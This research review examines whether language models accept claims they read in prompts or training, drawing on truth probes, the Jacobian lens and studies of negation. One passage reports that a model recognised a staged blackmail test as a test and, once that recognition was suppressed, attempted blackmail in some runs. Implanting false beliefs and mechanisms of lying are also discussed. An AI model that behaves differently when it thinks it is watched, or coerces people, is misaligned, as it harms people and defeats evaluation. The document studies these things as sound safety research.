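When a model acts on a claim from its prompt, its output may or may not credit the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger placed false sentences in a marked field of the system prompt and asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, about them. Of all the model's answers, 30 percent followed the false sentence, but only 8 percent did so without crediting the prompt. Nearly three-quarters of the answers that looked like endorsement were therefore closer to reporting. Their judge also read the model's written reasoning and counted phrases there such as "the provided facts say" as crediting the prompt.

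Attribution is the measure closest to the definition of endorsement used here, which requires the model to speak in its own voice, but it can mislead. "The article calls the lake salty" reports the claim without endorsing it, while "The lake is salty, as the article explains" endorses the claim and credits the source. Sutradhar and Roger's strict rule counts both as failures. A model can also omit the source without believing the claim. Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a model for not mentioning the prompt could teach it only to stop mentioning the prompt. Attribution is therefore more informative in models that haven't been trained to give or omit it.

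### Reading truth from activations

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true or false. They collect statements with known answers, run each through the model, and record the activations at the last token in one layer as a list of numbers $h$. The probe has a weight for each number, $w$, and a constant $b$, and it calculates

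$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the model itself, until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie.

*Not One Belief* (2026) gives a short history of the method. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier of this kind on true and false statements. Burns and colleagues found a way to train one without labeling the statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a straight line in the activations. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, which is the best reason to examine a model's internals. But they also found that probes trained on one set of questions often work badly on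 another.

Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only when the probe wrongly classified both the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This happened for most SDF claims except the egregious ones, as one might expect from the SDF models' behavior. It also happened for most of the prompted claims.

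So the probes classified as true the same kind of claims that prompted models dropped under challenge. The model may have accepted the claims shallowly, while nothing contradicted the prompt, and rejected them once someone gave it a reason to. Or the probes may have been detecting what the conversation treated as true, whether or not the model accepted it. The results fit both explanations, and choosing between them requires knowing what the probes track.

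### What a truth probe may be tracking

In a probe's training set, true statements usually differ from false ones in ways besides being true. They are more plausible, the surrounding text supports them, and they are what the model would generate and what an honest speaker would say. The probe can rely on any of these differences, and it will look accurate until it is tested on statements where that difference doesn't match truth.

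In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3, a Google model, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a couple of reversed answers. After that, false answers to new questions scored as more factual than true ones. The direction had apparently been tracking which answer was appropriate rather than which was true.

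*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. If a model follows its instructions in every example used to train a probe, the probe cannot learn to distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions call for. The probe may then fail even though another probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a second set of probes with opposite-day examples included, so that reversing the answers no longer made the probes wrong. They then ran Gemma through a scripted conversation about whether it was conscious, and another in which it talked about chakras and eventually called itself a god. The scores for its answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same. On questions related to the conversation, the scores reversed, even though another model had written the lines. When the script had two models argue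 about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth, which suggests that they partly depend on who is speaking. A science fiction story presented as a story in the prompt had a much weaker effect, so the probes do not simply score everything in the text as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play can change a probe's scores very little. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The model took on the character almost completely, but when challenged it defended the old beliefs only 14 percent of the time.

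This seems to conflict with the finding that a probe scored prompted claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they scored statements in Slocum's way, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the conflict. The prompts might, because Slocum's were meant to convince the model that a claim was true, while Sturgeon's assigned it a character. If that explains the difference, the probe does distinguish a claim that a text presents as fact from one that belongs to a role. The character still had some influence, since false claims that Darwin would have believed scored as more true during the role-play than false claims he would have rejected.

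The same figures also suggest that plausibility affects the score. After training, the period beliefs scored 0.43, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before the model was asked to play a part. Even then, these false beliefs were more than a third of the way from the typical falsehood to the typical truth. Many of them were once respectable, and models are trained on many old books. Lampinen and colleagues cite an argument by Ravfogel and colleagues that would explain this. A direction for truth can form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A probe would then partly track whether a statement tends to appear near true or false ones.

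The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes do not faithfully identify a model's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues place this criticism among wider worries about whether such methods still work on text unlike the text used to build them. Negation is a good check, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth and leaves nearly all its words in place. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a formula from Bürger and colleagues that shows what can go wrong. It treats the activations for statement $j$ in set $i$ as

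$$a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the set's average, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction is $t_G$, and $t_P$ is a direction that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. True and false statements therefore differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$ when affirmative and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ when negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$ and may fail on negated ones. Training on both kinds can isolate $t_G$.

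*Social Priors* applied a direction found in this way to versions of Qwen3-32B, each trained on documents about one of four rival worlds. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating claims from the model's own world lowered their scores, while negating claims from the other three worlds raised them. A probe that responded only to familiar wording would not produce this pattern. But the test can't show whether the scores reflect the model's own view or the view expressed in the documents it has learned to continue.

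Behaviour and probes can also disagree in the opposite direction from Slocum's prompted claims. A more thorough kind of character training made Sturgeon's Llama defend its character's beliefs 62 percent of the time, but raised their probe scores by only 0.12. Another version, made broadly malicious by narrow training on bad examples, defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. Its probe scores on claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, so how stubbornly these models argued did not predict the size of the internal change.

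### A probe that looks for implanted claims

An ordinary truth probe is trained on general knowledge, so it cannot learn what sets implanted claims apart. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe, which they call adversarial. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. If a single direction marks implanted falsehoods as false and ordinary truths as true, this procedure has a good chance of finding it.

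For most of the false claims, the probe found a direction that separated them from what the model knows. It found none for any of the SDF claims about events after the training data ends, or for three of the five about earlier events.

The probe's successes do not necessarily show that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the probe may have detected how the model learned them. A person can usually distinguish what she learned at school from what she read in last week's newspaper, and believe both. The generated documents differed from ordinary web pages, for example by using more words for surprise. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims to stop the probe from relying on such traces. When they left out the true claims, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier events, which suggests that it was then detecting whether a claim had been implanted, not whether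 it was false.

They also broke one of these probes down into more interpretable components. One component responded to how normal or conventional a statement was. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios and tended to count against a statement being true. If the model represents some implanted claims the way it represents suppositions, that would be a fairly good example of representation without acceptance. This evidence is only suggestive, because a component that usually responds to hypotheticals may also respond to other things.

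The failures also need careful interpretation, because a linear probe at one layer can miss a difference that the model encodes in another layer or in a nonlinear way, and each grade had only five claims.

### Reading words from activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which, unlike a truth probe, doesn't need a researcher to choose labels. For an activation in the middle of a model, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

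Suppose $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the final layer's activations at that token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these effects for a thousand prompts and average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average matters because, in any single prompt, an activation may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and apply $W_U$, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

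$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The readout consists of the highest-scoring tokens, which often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about its developer, Anthropic, and ignored them in its reply. The readout within the text of those results was full of words such as "fake", "false" and "fraud", so the model had apparently rejected the results without saying so.

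Models appear to use what the lens reads. In a staged scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in 71 percent of runs that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from its activations, that share fell to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, concludes that models keep some of their intermediate results in a space of this kind.

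Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to measure disbelief. At each token, they counted how many of the top ten words in the readout were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words related to falsehood and confusion, then averaged the counts over tokens and middle layers. In the original Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.534 right after a false sentence in the system prompt and 0.007 right after a true one. Versions of the model trained with SDF averaged 0.006 on the false claim they were trained on and 0.324 on false claims that other versions were trained on.

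A measure of disbelief should show that contrast. The result seems to conflict with Slocum's probes, which classified prompted falsehoods as true, but the models and prompts differed. Sutradhar and Roger gave a small model a single bare sentence, while Slocum and colleagues gave a much larger model the most persuasive of 20 prompts. Using both tools on the same prompts would show whether persuasion removes the falsity words or whether the tools measure different things.

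The count also has weaknesses. The lens can only detect words that are single tokens, and its output in the early layers is mostly uninterpretable. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "false" and "lake" in one readout might mean that the lake claim is false or that someone has falsely denied it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept appeared more in the readout when they told a model to ignore it than when they didn't mention it, so a text that calls a claim "false" may raise the count just by using the word.

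Further training might also change a model so much that a lens made for the original no longer works. *A topic detector, not a lie detector* reports that this happened with a model trained to hold certain beliefs, but it covers only one model and one broad topic. Sutradhar and Roger made a new lens for each of their trained models and got the same results as before.

### One claim in four frames

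A better test would hold the claim fixed and vary only how the text presents it. An experimenter could invent a Lake Orvel, so that the model can't rely on training data about a real lake such as Lake Geneva, and write four versions of a passage. One asserts that the lake is salty, one denies it, one reports that a guide said so, and one presents it as part of a novel. The table shows the expected results for a model that understands all four versions, treats the author as reliable, and distinguishes assertion, denial, report and fiction.

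| Measure | Asserted | Denied | Said by a guide | In a novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the lake salty?" | Yes | No | The guide said so | Unknown |
| Advice on watering tomatoes | Warns about salt | No warning | Suggests checking | No warning |
| "Are you sure?" | Defends or withdraws the claim | Defends or withdraws the denial | Repeats only what the guide said | Repeats only what the novel says |
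| Source credited | Optional | Optional | The guide | The novel |
| Truth probe on the bare claim | Rises | Falls | Rises slightly | Little change |
| Falsity words | Few | Some | Few | Few |

In the novel, the word "fictional" would also be worth counting. Gurnee and colleagues found that it often appeared in the readout when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character, though it was rare in the transcripts.

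The experimenter also needs to ask what each passage said, because a model that never took in the claim would pass every test of not endorsing it. A fifth group of runs, with no mention of salt, gives a baseline. The effect of a frame $f$ on any measure $m$ can then be compared with the effect of plain assertion:

$$R(f) = \frac{m(f) - m(\text{no mention})}{m(\text{asserted}) - m(\text{no mention})}$$

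An $R$ of 1 means that the model treats the framed claim like an assertion, and 0 means that the frame cancels the claim's effect. In an invented example, a model calls the lake salty 5 percent of the time when the claim isn't mentioned, 65 percent after the assertion and 17 percent after the novel, so $R$ for the novel is 0.2. A separate $R$ for each measure would show where the frame fails, since a model might answer direct questions correctly but still warn about the tomatoes. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. If that is right, the separate values are more informative than their average. The ratio is useless when assertion alone has no effect, as may happen with an egregious claim, so the design needs claims that range from plausible to egregious.

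The frame has to come before the claim. In "Lake Orvel is salty, the guide said", the activations at "salty" cannot depend on the guide, who is mentioned only later. If a probe classified the claim as true at that point, the result would fit all three views, because the model would have processed only a plain assertion. "It is not the case that Lake Orvel is salty" is a proper test because the negation comes first, and it also avoids the words on the falsity list.

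Testing the views also requires something like cognitive load. Gurnee and colleagues found that models had difficulty solving an arithmetic problem silently while holding an unrelated concept in mind, so such a problem could serve as the second task. The experimenter can test memory for source by putting a long stretch of other text between the passage and the question, or by training the model on the passages and then asking the question without showing them.

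| View | While reading the claim | With a second task | Once the frame is far away or absent | After a reminder of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinozan | Reads as true in all four frames, then rejected in some | Endorsed in all four | Endorsed wherever no rejection remains | Rejected if resources allow |
| Cartesian | No move towards "true" before judgement | Undecided, for true and false claims alike | Undecided, or a guess from what is usual | Judged according to the frame |
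| Source memory | Frames can differ from the start | Endorsed only if the model loses the link to the frame | Endorsement grows in the denied, guide and novel versions | Endorsement falls again |

The second task best separates the Spinozan and Cartesian accounts, provided that language models can answer "unsure" and that some of the denied claims are true. If a busy language model mistakes denied claims for true ones but remains accurate about asserted ones, the Spinozan account gains support. A guessing bias could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter should repeat the test in a prompt where most of the other statements are false. If the model is guessing based on what is usual, the bias should then reverse, as it did with the advertising claims.

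The first column is harder to test. If a model accepted a claim before rejecting it, the acceptance might appear in earlier layers than the rejection. Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality only from about a third of the way through the layers, and the effects they found stayed fairly constant after that. The Jacobian lens also shows little before that point. A defender of the Spinozan model could argue that acceptance happens in the early layers that neither tool can read, much as Mandelbaum's defenders can argue that it is too brief to measure in people.

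Because training spreads reading over many steps, the experimenter can save copies of the model along the way and ask each the same questions. On the Spinozan view, early copies should call the lake salty whichever version of the documents they trained on, and only later copies should learn not to if their documents denied the claim or put it in a novel. On the Cartesian view, copies that have not yet learned how the documents present the claim should be unsure about it. On the source view, a copy may answer correctly when the question mentions the novel and wrongly when it does not, so the experimenter should ask both kinds of question.

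## Do models accept claims they read in a prompt

If a model accepts a claim in its prompt and only then rejects it, the two steps might show up in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "Lake Geneva is a saltwater lake", and an experimenter has a truth probe for every layer, scaled so that known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1. On the Spinozan account, the sentence should score close to 1 in the early layers, as soon as the model has represented its meaning, and drop later, when the model draws on stored information about the lake. A true sentence should start high and stay high. On the Cartesian account, both sentences should start with the same score as words that make no claim, such as the list "Geneva, lake, saltwater", and then move apart.

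Layer-by-layer studies more often report how well true and false statements separate. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) used 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements to derive a truth direction for each layer of four models, and measured how often true statements scored higher on it than false ones. The rate first reached 90 percent at layer 20 of 42 in a Gemma model, layer 18 of 36 in a Qwen model, layer 14 of 32 in one Llama model, and layer 21 of 80 in another.

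So these models reliably sort true from false only a quarter to half of the way through. Unfortunately, both accounts predict that. If the early layers treated every statement as true, true and false statements would get the same score there, and they would also get the same score if the early layers treated none as true. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) has the same limitation. It trained probes to predict one model's eventual verdict on whether a philosophical statement was coherent, and they did little better than chance through much of the early network before improving abruptly. (The model called only 12 of 85 statements coherent, so the exact figures are shaky.)

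There is better evidence about when a model rejects a claim. Sutradhar and Roger used a lens to count falsity words in Qwen3-8B right after a false sentence, and the count peaked at layer 24 of 36. When they placed simple false statements from a standard collection in the system prompt without any tag, the middle layers averaged 1.74 falsity words in the lens's top ten. The model had apparently rejected the statements without being asked to judge them. But they fitted the lens only from layer 8 upwards, and a count of falsity words cannot show whether the model treated the sentence as true or left it open before the peak.

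### Wrong examples

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared the layers of language models given prompts that led them towards wrong answers. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, followed by a new item to classify. Some prompts labelled every example correctly, while others consistently swapped the labels, so that every positive sentence was called negative. The researchers tested eleven models, all now several generations old, on 14 datasets.

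They used the logit lens to see what a model would have answered partway through its layers. This method, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens, applies the model's own output step directly to an earlier layer's activations. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong labels, but it diverged at what they call the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept improving with right labels and fell with wrong ones, so removing the late layers made the model more accurate when the labels were wrong.

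| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement is clear in this comparison. Much of the effect came from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off five heads in late layers that copied labels from similar examples closed 39 percent of GPT-J's gap between right and wrong labels, while switching off five random heads barely helped.

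This is the reverse of the Spinozan order. If early layers accepted the wrong labels and later ones rejected them, removing the later layers should have made the model follow the wrong labels more often. But the result isn't good evidence for the Cartesian model either. Before the critical layer, the model did no worse with wrong labels than with right ones, so it may not have used the labels yet, let alone considered them neutrally. Halawi and colleagues suggest that a model encodes whether an example is correct only after that layer.

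A label is also a weak kind of claim. A model can treat forty consistently swapped labels as a rule for the task, and learn that rule without believing that a cheerful sentence is gloomy. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J followed the swap rather than making random mistakes.

### Denials

A model that misses the word "not" treats a denial as an assertion, much like a Spinozan reader who accepts a claim and never goes on to reject it. Early models often did this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were insensitive to negation. In that work, larger models did no better, or even did worse, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions.

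In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that a model can answer as though a statement's "not" were missing even when its activations contain the right answer. He compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that their developers had further trained as assistants. The models judged negated statements about geography, like "Paris is not in France". Laubrock used $d'$ to measure how well their answers separated true statements from false ones. A $d'$ of 0 means no separation, a negative value means the answers ranked false statements above true ones, and 4.54 means perfect separation in this study.

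| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In every base model, a probe trained on negated statements perfectly distinguished true ones from false ones. Yet the answers from OLMo 2 and Apertus barely reflected this distinction or reversed it. The Gemma base models rarely used the answer words, so their scores are less reliable. Further training mostly corrected the answers.

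Laubrock also took a probe trained on plain affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus it ranked them the wrong way round ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), so "Paris is not in France" would tend to score as true. The formula from Bürger and colleagues suggests why. If the probe has learned the direction $t_G + t_P$, the difference between true and false negated statements along it is

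$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

which is negative whenever the part that depends on the wording, $t_P$, is larger than the general truth direction, $t_G$. After training, the probe ranked the statements correctly (+0.69 and +3.05).

A Spinozan might say that these base models had affirmed "Paris is in France" and failed to take the further step of rejecting it. However, both models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, which is odd if they accept claims by default. The probe may also have been detecting whether a city and a country are associated, which doesn't require the model to accept any claim.

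To locate the improvement from training, Laubrock copied activations from the trained version into the base version, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement. It transferred 75 percent when the question came after the statement, so training had changed how the model processes a denial even before the question appears. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23 percent, while copying those of the words after it transferred 96 percent at layer 10. OLMo 2 seems to apply the "not" largely while reading the statement, and Apertus largely while preparing to answer, so the point at which a denial is judged may differ between models.

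Current models still fail on some negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had answered correctly without the "not", the models gave the same answer 37 to 71 percent of the time when it was added. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent. Across the open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated it.

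These questions are strange, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake, and they contain no claim to accept or reject. Yoon and colleagues' analysis of the successful cases is still relevant, because a Spinozan process should retrieve "Madrid" and then reject it. In Gemma 3 12B, the "not" first changed how the model processed words such as "the capital of", around layers 8 to 11, and its effect reached the last token of the prompt around layers 22 to 25. Later attention heads then attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", while other components promoted alternatives such as "Paris". So the model handles the "not" mainly by suppressing the original answer. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude.

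The results suggest that assistants usually handle a plain denial of a familiar fact well, but handle more unusual uses of "not" unreliably. A denial about the invented Lake Orvel would be a cleaner test.

### Other people's beliefs

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". The models distinguished Anna's belief from reality well, and they usually completed "The cup is" with the real colour.

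Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the answer about Anna. When they copied the activations along these directions from a prompt with a different colour, the model reported the new colour as her belief. The effect on answers about reality was 87 to 95 percent as strong as the effect on answers about Anna. A separate set of directions, in the question's activations, determined whose colour the model reported. Removing the direction for belief from OLMo 2 lowered its correct answers about Anna from 96 percent to zero.

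The model seems to represent "blue" in a form that leaves open whether the cup is blue, which looks like representation without acceptance. This also resembles source monitoring at recall. However, from the first layer after the input onwards, a simple classifier could distinguish perfectly between colour words that belonged to Anna's belief and those that belonged to reality. Source information is therefore available as the model reads, although it is absent from the directions that control the answer.

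The mechanism seems to be fairly general. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by the same researchers, tested paintings, dreams, films, the past, hypotheticals and reported speech as well as beliefs, in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Directions trained to control one kind of context also controlled others. Models might therefore handle a novel and a guide's report in much the same way, but the paper did not test denial. Its prompts also always gave the real colour. A harder test would mention only the belief of a character the model has reason to distrust, and then ask about the cup.

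Benchmarks seem to show that models are much worse at recognizing a user's belief when it is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. In early results, 15 models were 54.4 percent accurate on users' own false beliefs and 80.7 percent accurate on other people's. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2 percent for true ones to 64.4 percent for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

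In these failures, the models deny that the user holds a belief the user has just stated, which is almost the opposite of gullibility. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the task with ten newer open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models often checked whether the claim was true and answered that instead of whether the user believed it. They were right about false beliefs 25 percent of the time when their written reasoning was mainly fact-checking, and 76 percent of the time when it was not.

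To test whether fact-checking caused the mistakes, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent when they forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2 percent when they required it. They also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. It then recognised 71 percent of the false beliefs, up from 59, while its accuracy at identifying the claims as false fell only slightly, from 83 to 80 percent. The same change helped the other nine models little or not at all.

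The models can tell a belief from a fact, but they often assess claims without being asked to, as people did in Richter and colleagues' spelling task. This counts against the view that rejecting a claim is an optional step that takes effort, but it also doesn't fit very well with the view that readers stay neutral about a claim until they need to judge it.

### False premises and distraction

Models are much less critical of a false claim when a question takes it for granted. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) asked models about false claims, varying how strongly the questions presupposed them on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers at levels 0 and 4, with and without written reasoning.

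| Model | Level 0, no reasoning | Level 0, reasoning | Level 4, no reasoning | Level 4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 |

Reasoning helped more at level 4 than at level 0, though the difference was clear in only two of the three models. A Spinozan would expect this because rejecting a claim takes effort, but judgement can take effort in the Cartesian model too. A language model might also accept a premise because users usually know their subject, or go along with it out of deference. The wording of a false claim still greatly affects whether these models challenge it.

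*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of cognitive load. Models answered questions about plausible and implausible sentences while also doing another task. When the right answer was yes, the extra task mainly reduced accuracy on implausible sentences. The models often answered no when asked whether such a sentence had expressed its implausible meaning. They had apparently replaced the stated meaning with a more likely one, which is a failure to represent the claim, a step that comes before accepting or rejecting it. Some models also showed a guessing bias towards "yes".

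Even irrelevant text can make a model accept more false claims. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models text on other subjects before asking them about claims about wind energy. All five then accepted more false claims, although the text did not necessarily contain those claims. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones, which seems to count against a general shift towards agreeing with any claim.

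But models already accepted about 89 percent of the true claims, so that figure had little room to rise. Suppose they accepted 30 percent of the false claims at first (an invented figure), and the extra text added 0.85 to the log-odds of accepting any claim. Acceptance would then rise by about 20 points for false claims and 6 for true ones, which gives the same difference of 14. A general shift toward accepting claims could therefore explain the result. To measure how a claim in a prompt affects a model, researchers should compare it with a prompt containing other text of similar length, because comparing it with an empty prompt would make the claim look more persuasive than it is.

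### Believing the prompt or going along with it

A model that repeats a falsehood from its prompt may only be responding as the user seems to want. Results from Qwen3-8B give this explanation some support. When the model followed a false sentence, it usually named the prompt as its source, and its activations tended to contain words related to falsity. In another test, a user asked it whether the sentence was accurate and then contradicted it twice. The model upheld the sentence throughout in only about 2 of 320 conversations, though the 320 include conversations in which it never endorsed the sentence.

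The averages could still mislead, because some of Sutradhar and Roger's sentences were about events after the model's training data ends, which it had no way to check. If those were the sentences it followed, it may have accepted them and rejected the rest. Comparing the falsity words and the answer for each sentence would show whether the model follows claims it has marked as false.

Models often gave up prompted claims when Slocum and colleagues challenged them, but a gentler test would not question whether the claim is true. After the model has read that Lake Geneva is salty, the user could say that the next answer is for a geography exam and should describe the real world. A model that was playing along should now say that the lake is fresh, while one that had accepted the claim has no reason to change its answer. It would also help to include cases where nobody wants the falsehood repeated.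 For example, the model could find the claim on a web page while helping a user who is about to water tomatoes from the lake.

Researchers could also test for compliance by switching off parts of the model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that when models were instructed to lie, the lies depended on very few attention heads and a limited range of layers (13 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). If switching off those heads also stopped a model from repeating a false claim in its prompt, the model was probably complying rather than accepting the claim. If the model kept repeating the claim, acceptance would become more likely. The same heads might help the model use anything it has just read, so the experiment would also have to include true claims that the model could only have learned from the prompt.

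## Do models accept claims they are trained on, even when marked false

A claim in a prompt affects only that conversation, but training on a claim changes the model's weights and can affect every later conversation. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of documents that each begin "The following is false" and then describe the salt water of Lake Geneva. A person who read them would learn that somebody had made up a story about the lake. The model might learn that too, or it might learn that the lake is salty.

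Next-token training doesn't directly teach the model to treat the claim as false, because it rewards predicting the word "saltwater" whether the document begins "The following is false" or "The following is true". The training loss falls equally whether the model learns to predict the word only after the label or in every context. The difference appears only when somebody asks about the lake without the label, which never happens in the labelled documents. A label at the end of a document helps even less, because the model must predict the claim's words before it sees the label.

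### A toy calculation

A toy calculation shows how a claim can leak out from behind its label. The numbers are invented and do not come from any study. Let $z$ be the logit of "saltwater" after "Lake Geneva is a", and let $x$ be 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is not:

$$z = s + \ell x$$

The shared weight $s$ applies in every context, and the label-specific weight $\ell$ applies only when the label is present. At the start, $s$ is −4 and $\ell$ is 0, so the probability of "saltwater" is .02 with or without the label.

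Every training document has the label, so $x$ is always 1. If $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to "saltwater", the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is the same for both weights:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial \ell} = -(1-p)$$

Each training step therefore raises both weights by the same amount. Suppose training continues until the labelled logit is +4, a probability of .98. The logit has risen by 8, so each weight has risen by 4, and $s$ is now 0. When a user asks about the lake without the label, the probability of "saltwater" is .5, even though every document marked the claim false.

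Without the label, the logit generally ends up halfway between its starting value and +4, so the label protects best against claims the model initially found very unlikely.

| Starting logit | Probability before training | With the label afterwards | Without the label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | .27 | .98 | .82 |
| −4 | .02 | .98 | .50 |
| −8 | .0003 | .98 | .12 |

The equal split is an assumption. If the label's signal were twice as strong ($x=2$), the label-specific weight would account for more of the increase in the labelled logit, and the unlabelled probability in the middle row would be .08. If the signal were half as strong ($x=0.5$), that probability would be .92. The leak is also smaller if the model already assigns falsehoods a high probability after the label. For example, if $\ell$ starts at 6, the labelled logit starts at +2 and needs to rise by only 2. The shared weight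 then rises by 1, and the unlabelled probability is .05.

Unlabelled counterexamples can remove the leak. Suppose half the documents have the label and call the lake salty, and the other half have no label and call it fresh. The unlabelled documents lower $s$ without affecting $\ell$. If training takes small steps, the unlabelled probability of "saltwater" first rises from .02 to about .17, then falls as the label-specific weight grows. By the time the labelled probability reaches .98, the unlabelled one is about .03.

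That temporary rise makes it harder to interpret tests on copies of a model saved during training. If early copies call the lake salty and later ones don't, the model would look like a Spinozan reader who accepts a claim and then rejects it, but the toy model shows the same pattern without any stage of acceptance or rejection.

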